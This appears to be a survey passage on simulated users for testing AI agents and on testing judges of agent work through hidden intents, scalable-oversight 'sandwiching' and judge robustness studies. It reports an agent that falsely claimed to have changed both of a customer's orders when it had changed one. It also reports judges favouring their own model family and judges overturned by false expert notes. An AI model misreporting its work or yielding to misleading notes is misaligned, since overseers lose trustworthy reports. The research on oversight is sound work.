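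The researchers started from recorded sessions in which people and agents produced something together. For each session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a profile of the user's goal, constraints, preferences, manner and reasons for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user twice with the same agent, opening message and files, first in the normal set-up and then with one thing changed.

### Ten kinds of damage

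The table groups the changes by what they mainly affect.

| Affects | Damage | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of agents | Favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors and accepts its flawed work |
| Comparison of agents | Lasting grudge | Stays dissatisfied with any agent, because the profile treats annoyance with the original agent as a character trait |
| Group behaviour | Approval of broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts |
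| Group behaviour | Early stop | Ends after about half as many messages as the real user wrote |
| Group behaviour | Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages |
| Individual session | Changed goal | Steers towards a plausible alternative, such as a case analysis instead of a court petition |
| Individual session | Dropped constraints | Forgets firm requirements that are not in the opening message |
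| Individual session | Swapped manner | Writes in a contrasting style, for example like a bureaucrat |
| Individual session | Co-debugging | Diagnoses faults and proposes fixes |
| Individual session | Changed language | Switches from English to Chinese, or from another language to English |

Even undamaged simulated users make some of these mistakes. In one session, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both images, while another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The undamaged simulated user called both results "perfect".

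### What the existing measures missed

The researchers tested three existing sets of measures, adapted from SimulatorArena, SWE-Together and VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users. They counted a damage as detected if at least one measure in a set fell by more than chance would explain. The SimulatorArena and SWE-Together sets each detected six of the ten damages, and the VISTA set detected five. No set detected favouritism. Two of the three sets missed the changed goal, and two missed the dropped constraints, although both damages alter the intent that a benchmark relies on.

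The sets missed different damages, so together they detected nine of the ten. Benchmark builders often want a single number, but combining each set's measures into one score gave worse results. In groups of 100 sessions, all three combined scores ranked simulated users who approved broken work above undamaged ones almost every time.

One reason is that some of the measures, such as SWE-Together's User Correction, were designed to rate agents. Treating a low correction count as a good score for simulated users favours those who never complain. The approving users made about seven fewer corrections per session than the undamaged ones.

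The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten damages, but they chose the damages themselves and designed their set in response to what the other measures had missed, which weakens this evidence. The rule for detection was also lenient. It counted the early stop as detected based on a measure of constraints, although the undamaged replay scored better on that measure in only 56 percent of pairs, with ties counting as half.

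For favouritism, the difference between a hit and a miss was small. Favouritism lowered agreement with the reference ranking of agents by 0.04 on the researchers' new measure and by 0.03 on SimulatorArena's, whose margin of error just reached zero. But the new measure was much better at screening. Given one set of replays in which the user always favoured an agent and one in which it never did, the new measure scored the fair set higher 99 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the best older measure. When only a tenth of the favoured agent's replays were biased, the new measure did so 55 percent of the time, little better than chance.

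Human raters also did poorly. Shown a damaged and an undamaged replay side by side, they picked out the damaged one 56 percent of the time, counting "unsure" as half a correct answer. When the damage was a change of language, they reached only 68 percent, and two raters gave the same answer for only a tenth of those pairs. A change of language should be obvious, so the instructions to the raters may have been unclear.

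### Agents, groups and individuals

The proposed measures work at three levels. At the first, a judge labels the simulated user's reactions, and each agent gets a satisfaction score:

satisfaction = (acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / all labelled reactions

The researchers rank the agents by this score and compare their ranking with a reference based on real people. Oddly, a user who gives up in disgust raises the score as much as one who leaves satisfied, because the formula counts a stop in the agent's favour.

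The second level compares simulated users with people as a group on the kinds of messages they write, how long and varied those messages are, how their reactions change after an agent's error, and how much of the information comes from the user. The third level compares each replay with the original session to check whether the simulated user kept the person's goal, constraints, manner, and standards.

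Group-level scores can also mislead, since they rise when simulated users stop too early. The undamaged simulated user wrote more messages than people do, so cutting its sessions short made the group look more realistic. Similarly, replacing half of the replays with ones in which the user approved broken work raised the score for kinds of message, probably because the undamaged user complained too much. Because one fault can hide another in a group average, it is worth checking individual sessions as well.

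The researchers then scored six undamaged simulated users on 351 real sessions involving 348 people and 23 languages. They rated each of the three levels from 0 to 100 and used the geometric mean as the overall score.

| Simulated user | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Individual sessions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
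| Profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulated user led at all three levels. SimulatorArena's was the best at ranking agents. It ordered 30 of the 36 possible pairs of nine agents correctly (Kendall's τ = 0.67), while Claude Sonnet 5 ordered 26 correctly (τ = 0.44). Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like the real group, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions, and bias toward its own model family could have helped Claude Sonnet 5.

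Ranking agents is the most useful of the three tests and the hardest to carry out. The reference here came from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, and a team with that much real data has less need for a simulated user.

### Wishes that came from the agent

Comparing a replay with the original session assumes that the session shows what the person wanted all along. In one example in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a person who wanted to start a YouTube channel settled on alternate history, but the simulated user chose internet mysteries. The simulated user got full marks on VISTA's and SWE-Together's measures but showed a major drift from the goal on the new intent measure.

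The new measure treats a choice that formed during the conversation as a goal that existed before it. In this case, the real person had asked only for a popular subject that few others covered, and chose alternate history after the agent suggested it. The simulated user asked its own agent for three new ideas and chose one of them. A real person shown the same three might have made the same choice.

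The profiles can contain the same mistake. One person asked for speech software that runs on an ordinary processor, and the agent picked two particular models. The profile then listed both models as the user's requirements, so a new agent that picked different but equally good models would face an objection the real user never raised.

Many researchers train a simulated user on recorded conversations, each labeled as a whole with a description such as "frustrated" or "made a purchase". The label depends partly on what the agent in the recording did, so it gives the simulated user information about a future that may not happen with another agent. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) call this look-ahead bias and explain that it distorts tests of new agents.

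In their example, a shop's agent can recommend one of two items. Customers buy the first 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so the share of conversations that ended in a purchase was

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

A new agent always recommends the first item and should sell to 80 percent of customers. But if half the simulated users are labeled "made a purchase", as in the recordings, half will buy, and the new agent will look no better than the old one.

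Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies. Experimenters can use only traits that were fixed before the conversation, such as low patience, have the simulated user update its state every turn from what has happened so far, or tell it how the new agent is meant to behave. Combining the second and third worked best in a test with shopping assistants that the simulated users had not met in training. In conversations of six or more turns, the amount that simulated users wrote varied 7.19 times as much as it did among real people with the standard method, and 1.07 times as much with the combined remedy. This result doesn't show that the simulated users asked for the right things.

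A planted intent meets the first condition because the experimenters write it before any agent acts. Intents inferred from recorded sessions are more likely to fail it, since an agent was already influencing the person.

### Making the model sound less like an assistant

Language models that play users tend to slip back into the helpful manner of an assistant. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this inside a model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on 720 conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. If *h* stands for the numbers that one layer of the model computes as it starts a reflection, the role vector is the average difference over all conversations *d* in the collection *D*:

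*v* = (1/|*D*|) Σ [*h*(*d*, user) − *h*(*d*, assistant)]

The subtraction removes most of what the two reflections share, such as the topic, and leaves a direction that separates users from assistants. In 100 longer conversations, the model's position along this direction moved away from the user's side over time. Researchers can use this to watch the drift as it happens.

They can also push the model back by adding a multiple of *v* to its internal state while it writes. In maths tutoring, this raised the simulated students' similarity to real ones from 2.61 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, with all of the gain coming from writing style. The strongest push also made the students express doubt in 57 percent of their messages, compared with 34 percent for real students and 39 percent without the push. When the model also had a profile of a particular student's writing style, the same push lowered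 similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. Jeong and colleagues had found a direction for users in general, so adding it partly overrides what makes each user different.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) describes a system, CUE, meant to capture those individual differences. CUE compresses a recorded session into a list of numbers, and a small language model turns the list into written instructions on how to behave. Any larger model can follow these instructions, along with a few example messages from similar sessions. CUE can also generate new lists to simulate users who were never recorded. It learned from comparisons between what people wrote and what four simulated users would have written in their place.

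Kantharuban and Mueller tested whether agents succeed as often with these users as with people. They used 483 of the human conversations from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, in which the agent, GPT-5.2, had succeeded 61 percent of the time. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the user. A judge also tried to tell the simulated users from people, and the first column of figures shows how far its accuracy was from the 50 percent expected by guessing. A score of 50 would mean that the judge was always right. PPol and RealUserSim are two other methods for giving simulated users personalities.

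| Instructions for the user | Judge's distance from guessing (points) | Error in the agent's success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No personality | 38 | 21 |
| PPol | 17 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 32 | 32 |
| CUE | 14 | 12 |

CUE's simulated users were the hardest to tell from people and gave the best estimate of the agent's success. But PPol's users were much harder to tell from people than users with no personality, and they gave a worse estimate. CUE's advantage depended on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini, its error was 9 points, the same as with no personality. With Llama 3.1 8B, its error was 35 points, compared with 21 for no personality. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore recommend measuring agreement on outcomes directly. They tested only one agent on these tasks, so they could not check whether CUE ranks agents correctly.

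### Keeping the agenda outside the conversation

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, worked on exactness instead. They brought back the stack of things still to say from the agenda-based simulators of 2007, but let a language model operate it. GPT-5.1 first turns the written goal into a user profile and a list of tasks. After each message from the agent, the simulated user takes two separate steps. In the first, it updates the stack with one or more of four commands:

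- **Push** puts a new item on top. If the agent asks for a postcode before it can process a return, giving the postcode comes first.
- **Pop** removes the top item once the user has dealt with it.
- **Modify** changes a waiting item when a condition comes true, for instance when the shop can do only one of the two exchanges a customer wants.
- **Wait** leaves the stack as it is.

In the second step, the model writes the user's message from the updated stack, so it no longer has to determine what remains to be done and write the message at the same time.

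On the retail tasks of τ³-bench, a corrected version of τ²-bench, simulated users with ARGUS violated their constraints in 21.7 percent of conversations, compared with 39.3 to 46.6 percent for five other methods. Zheng and colleagues also found that, in conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one rule of behaviour 33.6 percent of the time with ARGUS and 48.1 to 60.6 percent of the time with the other methods. Many of these users had helped the agent by revealing something too early or by giving way when it struggled.

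Even with an explicit agenda, the simulated user did not behave as intended in a third of the successes. The language model that judged the violations also played the agent, though this was true for every method. The stack also can't correct a mistake in the first reading of the goal, and it suits only goals that can be written as a list of tasks.

### Exact intent before a human voice

When the simulated user supplies the ground truth, sticking to its assigned intent matters more than sounding human. Suppose the manager wants closed accounts left out of the customer report, but the simulator departs from that intent and tells the agent to keep them. The agent follows the instruction, the verifier fails it, and the simulator's error will look like the agent's.

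If the simulated manager instead remembers everything but writes in long, polite sentences, the task may be easier than with the real manager, but an agent that passes has still produced the right file. Experimenters can estimate how much easier by trying some of the tasks with people. The difference may be small, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench despite its low style score in the User-Sim Index.

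A simulated user also has to be exact about when it reveals a detail and what work it accepts. Its style matters when the test is about style, for example whether an agent can cope with three-word replies. If the simulated user's approval is the score, with no separate verifier, its reactions must match people's reactions too.

Exactness is also easier to check than realism or a ranking, because it only requires comparing each of the simulated user's messages with the written intent it was given. Measuring realism requires recordings of people, and testing a ranking requires thousands of them.

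## Using hidden intents to test those who judge agent work

Most agent work has no verifier, so a person or a language model looks at the finished file and decides whether to accept it. When experimenters give a simulated user a hidden intent, they know whether the file is right and the judge doesn't, so they can use the agent's work to test the judge.

### People between a model and an expert

The design comes from research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" experiments, which place a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. For example, people without medical training might try to get reliable health advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. Doctors would check how well they did only at the end.

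*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it does the task well, and then the experts review the result. In the outer loop, researchers change the method of supervision and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because it will eventually have to work where no expert can check the result.

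Their own experiment replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. Some came from exams in specialised subjects (MMLU). Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to search (QuALITY). Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, which is now outdated.

| Who answered | MMLU, correct | QuALITY, correct |
|---|---|---|
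| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but they were also overconfident. On the MMLU questions where their combined vote reached 99 percent confidence, the highest possible, only 81 percent of the answers were correct. Each task had only four participants after Bowman and colleagues excluded one person in each group who beat the model unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they never had to work out for themselves whether their method was reliable.

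### The planted intent in the expert's place

In a task with a hidden intent, the planted intent and its verifier replace the expert, the agent is the capable model, and the judge is the non-expert. Participants in the 2022 experiment lacked knowledge or time, but a judge of the customer report may know spreadsheets well and still not know that the manager wants closed accounts left out. To separate ignorance of the intent from poor judgment, experimenters can have the same judge assess the same work with and without being told the intent.

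Suppose that several agents have produced 100 versions of the customer report, and the verifier passes 60 of them. One judge assesses all 100 under three conditions, with these invented results:

| What the judge has | Right files accepted (of 60) | Wrong files accepted (of 40) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and file | 54 | 30 | 64% |
| Request, file and a chance to question the simulated manager | 56 | 16 | 80% |
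| Request, file and the full intent | 57 | 6 | 91% |

The judge makes nine mistakes even when it knows the full intent, either through carelessness or because the verifier is wrong. It loses another 27 points when it doesn't know the intent, and recovers 16 of them (59 percent) by asking questions.

A judge that accepted every file would score 60 percent, so a score of 64 percent is only slightly better. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make the same point about a rule of always believing the AI system. Because current models mostly choose the correct answer, this rule would beat many careful methods of supervision, although it involves no supervision. A test of judges should therefore include plenty of wrong work and report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected files separately.

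### A website described through closed questions

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, February 2026) is the closest thing to a sandwiching experiment with hidden intents. It studies people who want a website but can't specify it like a professional. For each of 37 test cases, a language model turned the visible parts of a real website and public information about it into a requirements document, which is the hidden intent. The agent sees only a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" and has to produce its own requirements document.

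The method is meant to make supervision easy for the user. A model uses the request to draw up a tree of topics with five main branches: the product overview, core functions, general qualities such as speed, business rules, and the user's experience of the site. It works through the tree one topic at a time and asks closed questions, which the user answers by picking or ranking options, or by saying "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, the model summarises what it has learned and uses it to revise the rest of the tree. When it has covered every topic, another model call turns the collected preferences into the document.

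To score the result, a language model splits the hidden document into separate requirements *R*, and a judge decides whether the agent's document *D* satisfies each requirement *r*:

alignment = (1/|*R*|) Σ [1 if *r* is satisfied in *D*, otherwise 0]

The table compares the question tree with a free conversation and with coding tools that received the opening request and could ask nothing.

| Model that writes the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Question tree |
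|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues' headline result is that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54 percent higher with the tree than with a free conversation (0.554 against 0.359). But the free conversation did worse than no conversation at all, and the tree's improvement over Gemini CLI was 19 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tree scored less than 4 percent higher than Claude Code (0.618 against 0.597). The 54 percent also depends on how the scores for the five parts of the document are combined, since their plain average rises by 31 percent. GPT-5's results are better evidence for the method, because the tree beat both alternatives by at least a third.

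Claude Code met about 60 percent of the requirements from a one-sentence request, without asking any questions. Anyone would guess that a recipe site needs a search box and should work on a phone. Such requirements are hardly hidden, and they raise every score in the table. HiL-Bench has models attempt each task without the missing details, a check that would have exposed these requirements. Scoring only the requirements that the coding tools missed would show more clearly what the questions contributed.

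The better documents also seem to have led to better websites. Sites that Claude Opus 4.5 built from documents made with the tree had an alignment score of 0.656, compared with 0.338 for sites built from documents made without questions. Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the sites, but people who scored the working sites favoured the ones based on the tree too.

### Learning from "don't care"

Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to ask the questions. One reward needs only the user's replies:

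user reward = −("don't care" replies / all replies)

With this reward alone, average alignment rose from 0.527 to 0.536. (Another table in the paper gives the starting point as 0.532, which would halve the gain.) Adding rewards calculated from the hidden document raised it to 0.559. With GPT-5 instead of Gemini writing the documents, the three figures were 0.616, 0.629 and 0.659.

Zhou and colleagues see the gain from user replies as a sign that feedback from non-experts can improve a stronger model. The gain is small, and the simulated user may have made it possible. That user answers from the hidden document, so "don't care" probably often means that the document doesn't mention the topic. The model then learns from the reward which topics such documents cover. A real person who says this may be bored, or indifferent to something the site needs.

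### A non-expert who has read the requirements

In the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert, who is meant to represent somebody who cannot state the requirements, but its prompt contained the whole requirements document. (GPT-5 and Claude would not say that they didn't know or didn't care.) With the document, DeepSeek-R1 can pick the matching option as soon as a question offers one. That makes it a fair model of a person who knows what they want when they see it, but a poor model of a café owner who has never thought about how often a website should back up its data. The prompt can tell DeepSeek-R1 to say "don't know", but it then has to answer as if it had not read the requirement.

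The human checks don't resolve this question, because the annotators had also read the hidden requirements. They chose the next answer in 272 unfinished conversations and agreed 72.2 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues used the agreed answers as the standard, and DeepSeek-R1 matched only 67.7 percent of them.

They also hired one non-expert to go through ten cases, again with the requirements at hand. Alignment rose as this person answered more questions. One case was a tool that monitors how fast websites load. When asked how sensitive its alerts should be, how to define "slow" and which regions to cover, the person answered "recommended" to the first two questions and "global coverage" to the third. The finished document left out two requirements in the hidden one, access for other programs and a command-line tool, which a user can't convey by accepting recommendations.

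Experimenters could make the simulated user more like a real non-expert by dividing the document between it and the verifier. The simulated user would hold only what a site's owner would know, such as who the customers are and which pages matter most. The verifier would hold the technical requirements that follow from the owner's aims. The score would then also measure how much expertise the agent adds, which is the reason for supervising a more capable model.

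In this experiment the non-expert guides the work before it exists and never has to decide whether a finished website is acceptable.

### Judges of simulated conversations

Companies often choose between versions of a customer-service agent by letting each one talk to simulated customers and having a language model score the conversations. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared such scores with the verifier's results on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks. The comparison covered 25 agents from six developers and about 3,700 conversations.

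The judges worked from two sets of instructions. An "informed" judge saw the customer's goal, the whole conversation and the agent's tool calls, and scored mainly whether the agent had followed company policy and solved the problem. A "shopper" judge saw only what the customer and agent said to each other, and rated how the conversation felt.

The informed judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the agents much as the verifier did, with a correlation of 0.94. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 points, it preferred the worse agent in less than 1 percent of pairs. In the 87 closer pairs, it did so 31 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of these may not be the judge's mistakes, because each success rate has a standard error of 3 to 6 points and the verifier's order could be wrong. Averaging four judges didn't help, since they tended to get the same pairs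 wrong. The errors on close pairs are a serious weakness because developers mostly compare versions that are nearly equal.

The difference between judges was large for single conversations. The last column of the table gives the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three people also rated a sample of 150 conversations, which had a higher failure rate.

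| Judge | Share of all conversations that failed | Share of accepted conversations that failed | Success scored above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed judge | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Shopper judge | 40.2% | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| Three people | 57.3% | 57.5% | 0.44 |

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it is given, not on how capable it is. That is plausible, but the two model judges were also asked different questions. In a fair comparison, both would be asked whether the agent had solved the problem, and only one would be denied the goal and tool calls.

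The human ratings need the same caution. Like the shopper judge, the raters saw only the spoken conversation, and they were told to rate how it felt to be served, not the mechanics. Their ratings are good evidence that a pleasant conversation doesn't mean the task was completed. One agent, cut off after six steps, completed none of its tasks but still scored 4.64 out of 7, higher than the 4.15 for the same model running normally. Similarly, the τ-bench participants called most of the failed conversations successful. But ratings of how the service felt can't show how well people recognise success when they are looking for it.

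The informed judge, which knew the user's goal, also made mistakes. Of the 150 conversations that people rated, it accepted 63, but 30 of those had failed. In one of the failures, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple V-neck in size S. The agent reported that it had made both changes, but it had left one order as it was. The informed judge gave this conversation 7 out of 7, even though it had the list of tool calls as well as the goal.

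### Claude judges and Claude agents

*GAUGE* also estimates how much a judge favours agents from its own model family. Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher scores than GPT-5.5 to both Claude agents and other agents, but the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents on the seven-point scale. Rankings changed little between the two judges, with a correlation of 0.92.

Bodhwani and colleagues call this self-preference, but GPT-5.5 may equally be undervaluing Claude. The verifier ranked the four versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 first, second, fourth and fifth. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked them between fourth and eighth, and GPT-5.5 between eighth and eleventh. Both judges gave the top three places to GPT agents. Whichever explanation is right, 0.75 points could decide whether an agent passes a fixed threshold, even if its rank stays the same.

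### A false note from an expert

A judge can also find the right evidence and then disregard it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) tested four models that judged finished agent work using tools to read files, query databases and run code. Each judge assessed each task three times, and the majority decided the verdict. The judge then repeated the process with a note in its prompt, either true or false, that contradicted its first verdict. For example, if the judge had passed the work, the note said that a domain expert had reviewed it and found some requirements unmet.

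The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. The last column of the table shows the judge's remaining accuracy if it gets a note only when its first verdict was right. The shares in the second column are calculated from the counts for all five task collections.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy with misleading notes |
|---|---|---|---|
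| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% (287 of 747) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% (196 of 691) | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% (169 of 707) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% (78 of 731) | 74.7% | 66.8% |

The most accurate judge became the least accurate. Reversal rates also varied greatly by task, from 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified to 77 percent for Qwen3-235B on a small set of database tasks. The 3 percent figure may understate how easily Claude Sonnet 4.6 is swayed, because it had done the SWE-bench work itself, and Brown and colleagues suspect that it favoured its own solutions. Even a casual remark from someone who claimed only to have skimmed the work overturned 11 percent of correct verdicts on average. Some verdicts would probably change on a rerun even without the notes, so the notes may not have caused every reversal.

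In 75 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's reversals and 67 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, the judge had reached the correct conclusion and then abandoned it. One task was to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the records, checked their contents, and acknowledged that the evidence pointed to success, but still marked the work as failed out of deference to the expert.

In a test of remedies, warning Claude Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut its harmful reversals from 18 to 5 percent. But the warning also cut helpful reversals, in which the reviews corrected a judgment that was wrong at first, from 30 to 12 percent.

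These tasks have verifiers and no hidden intent, so the judge could in principle establish the truth from the request and the files, but it often can't when the intent is hidden. If a colleague writes in a note that the manager wanted closed accounts left out, that note may be the judge's only clue to what she meant, and ignoring it would be a mistake. A test with planted intents could include both true and false notes and measure how well a judge tells them apart.

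### What a full test of judges would need

People should take this test as well as models, since people often make the final decision to accept or reject an agent's work. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (October 2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes left an error in its code. Participants readily noticed errors that made an automatic check fail, but often missed errors that passed the checks, and still felt confident. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company decided whether a computer-use agent had answered correctly. Half of the answers were wrong, so accepting every answer would have scored 50 percent. However, these participants had to imagine that they had set the tasks, and none had a private preference that the agent could miss. Experimenters could add one by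 giving each participant only the vague request at first and the full intent in a second round, as in the customer report example.

The tasks should also be long. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* had about five minutes per task, which is not enough time to check several days' work in full. Someone judging work that long has to choose what to inspect, and choosing well is part of the skill of judging. Experimenters could give the simulated user several hidden intents that affect different stages of the work, have the work violate some of them, and record which ones the judge checked.

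Many such tasks have more than one acceptable outcome, so a strict verifier can mark a judge wrong for approving a good alternative. Whether the work meets a condition can also be a matter of opinion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming, and expects experts to disagree on some such questions. For disputed work, a test could require the judge to give a probability and score it against the share of experts who would accept the work, so that a judge who is certain either way would lose points.

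Judges will increasingly have a model to help them, and this helper must not have access to the hidden intent. If the intent is in the helper's prompt or training data, or in the agent's files, the judge can score well by repeating the helper's answer.

Even without access to the intent, a helper makes a judge's score hard to interpret, since the score may reflect the helper's honesty more than the judge's care. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose running every case twice, with a helper that argues once for the correct verdict and once for the wrong one. The score is

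difference = log *p*(correct) − log *p*(wrong)

where each *p* is the probability that the judge gives to a verdict after the helper has argued for it. Suppose a version of the customer report is wrong. When the helper says so, the judge puts the probability that it is wrong at 0.8. When the helper defends the report, the judge puts the probability that it is right at 0.6. The difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. At zero, a helper would persuade the judge equally well with a lie.

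In a small demonstration with 100 maths questions and models from 2024, the judge, GPT-4o mini, did better when two helpers argued against each other. When it could question a single helper, it did worse than with no help. In this method, the experimenters tell models to argue for a falsehood, so a judge who resists these arguments might still believe a model that misleads without being told to.
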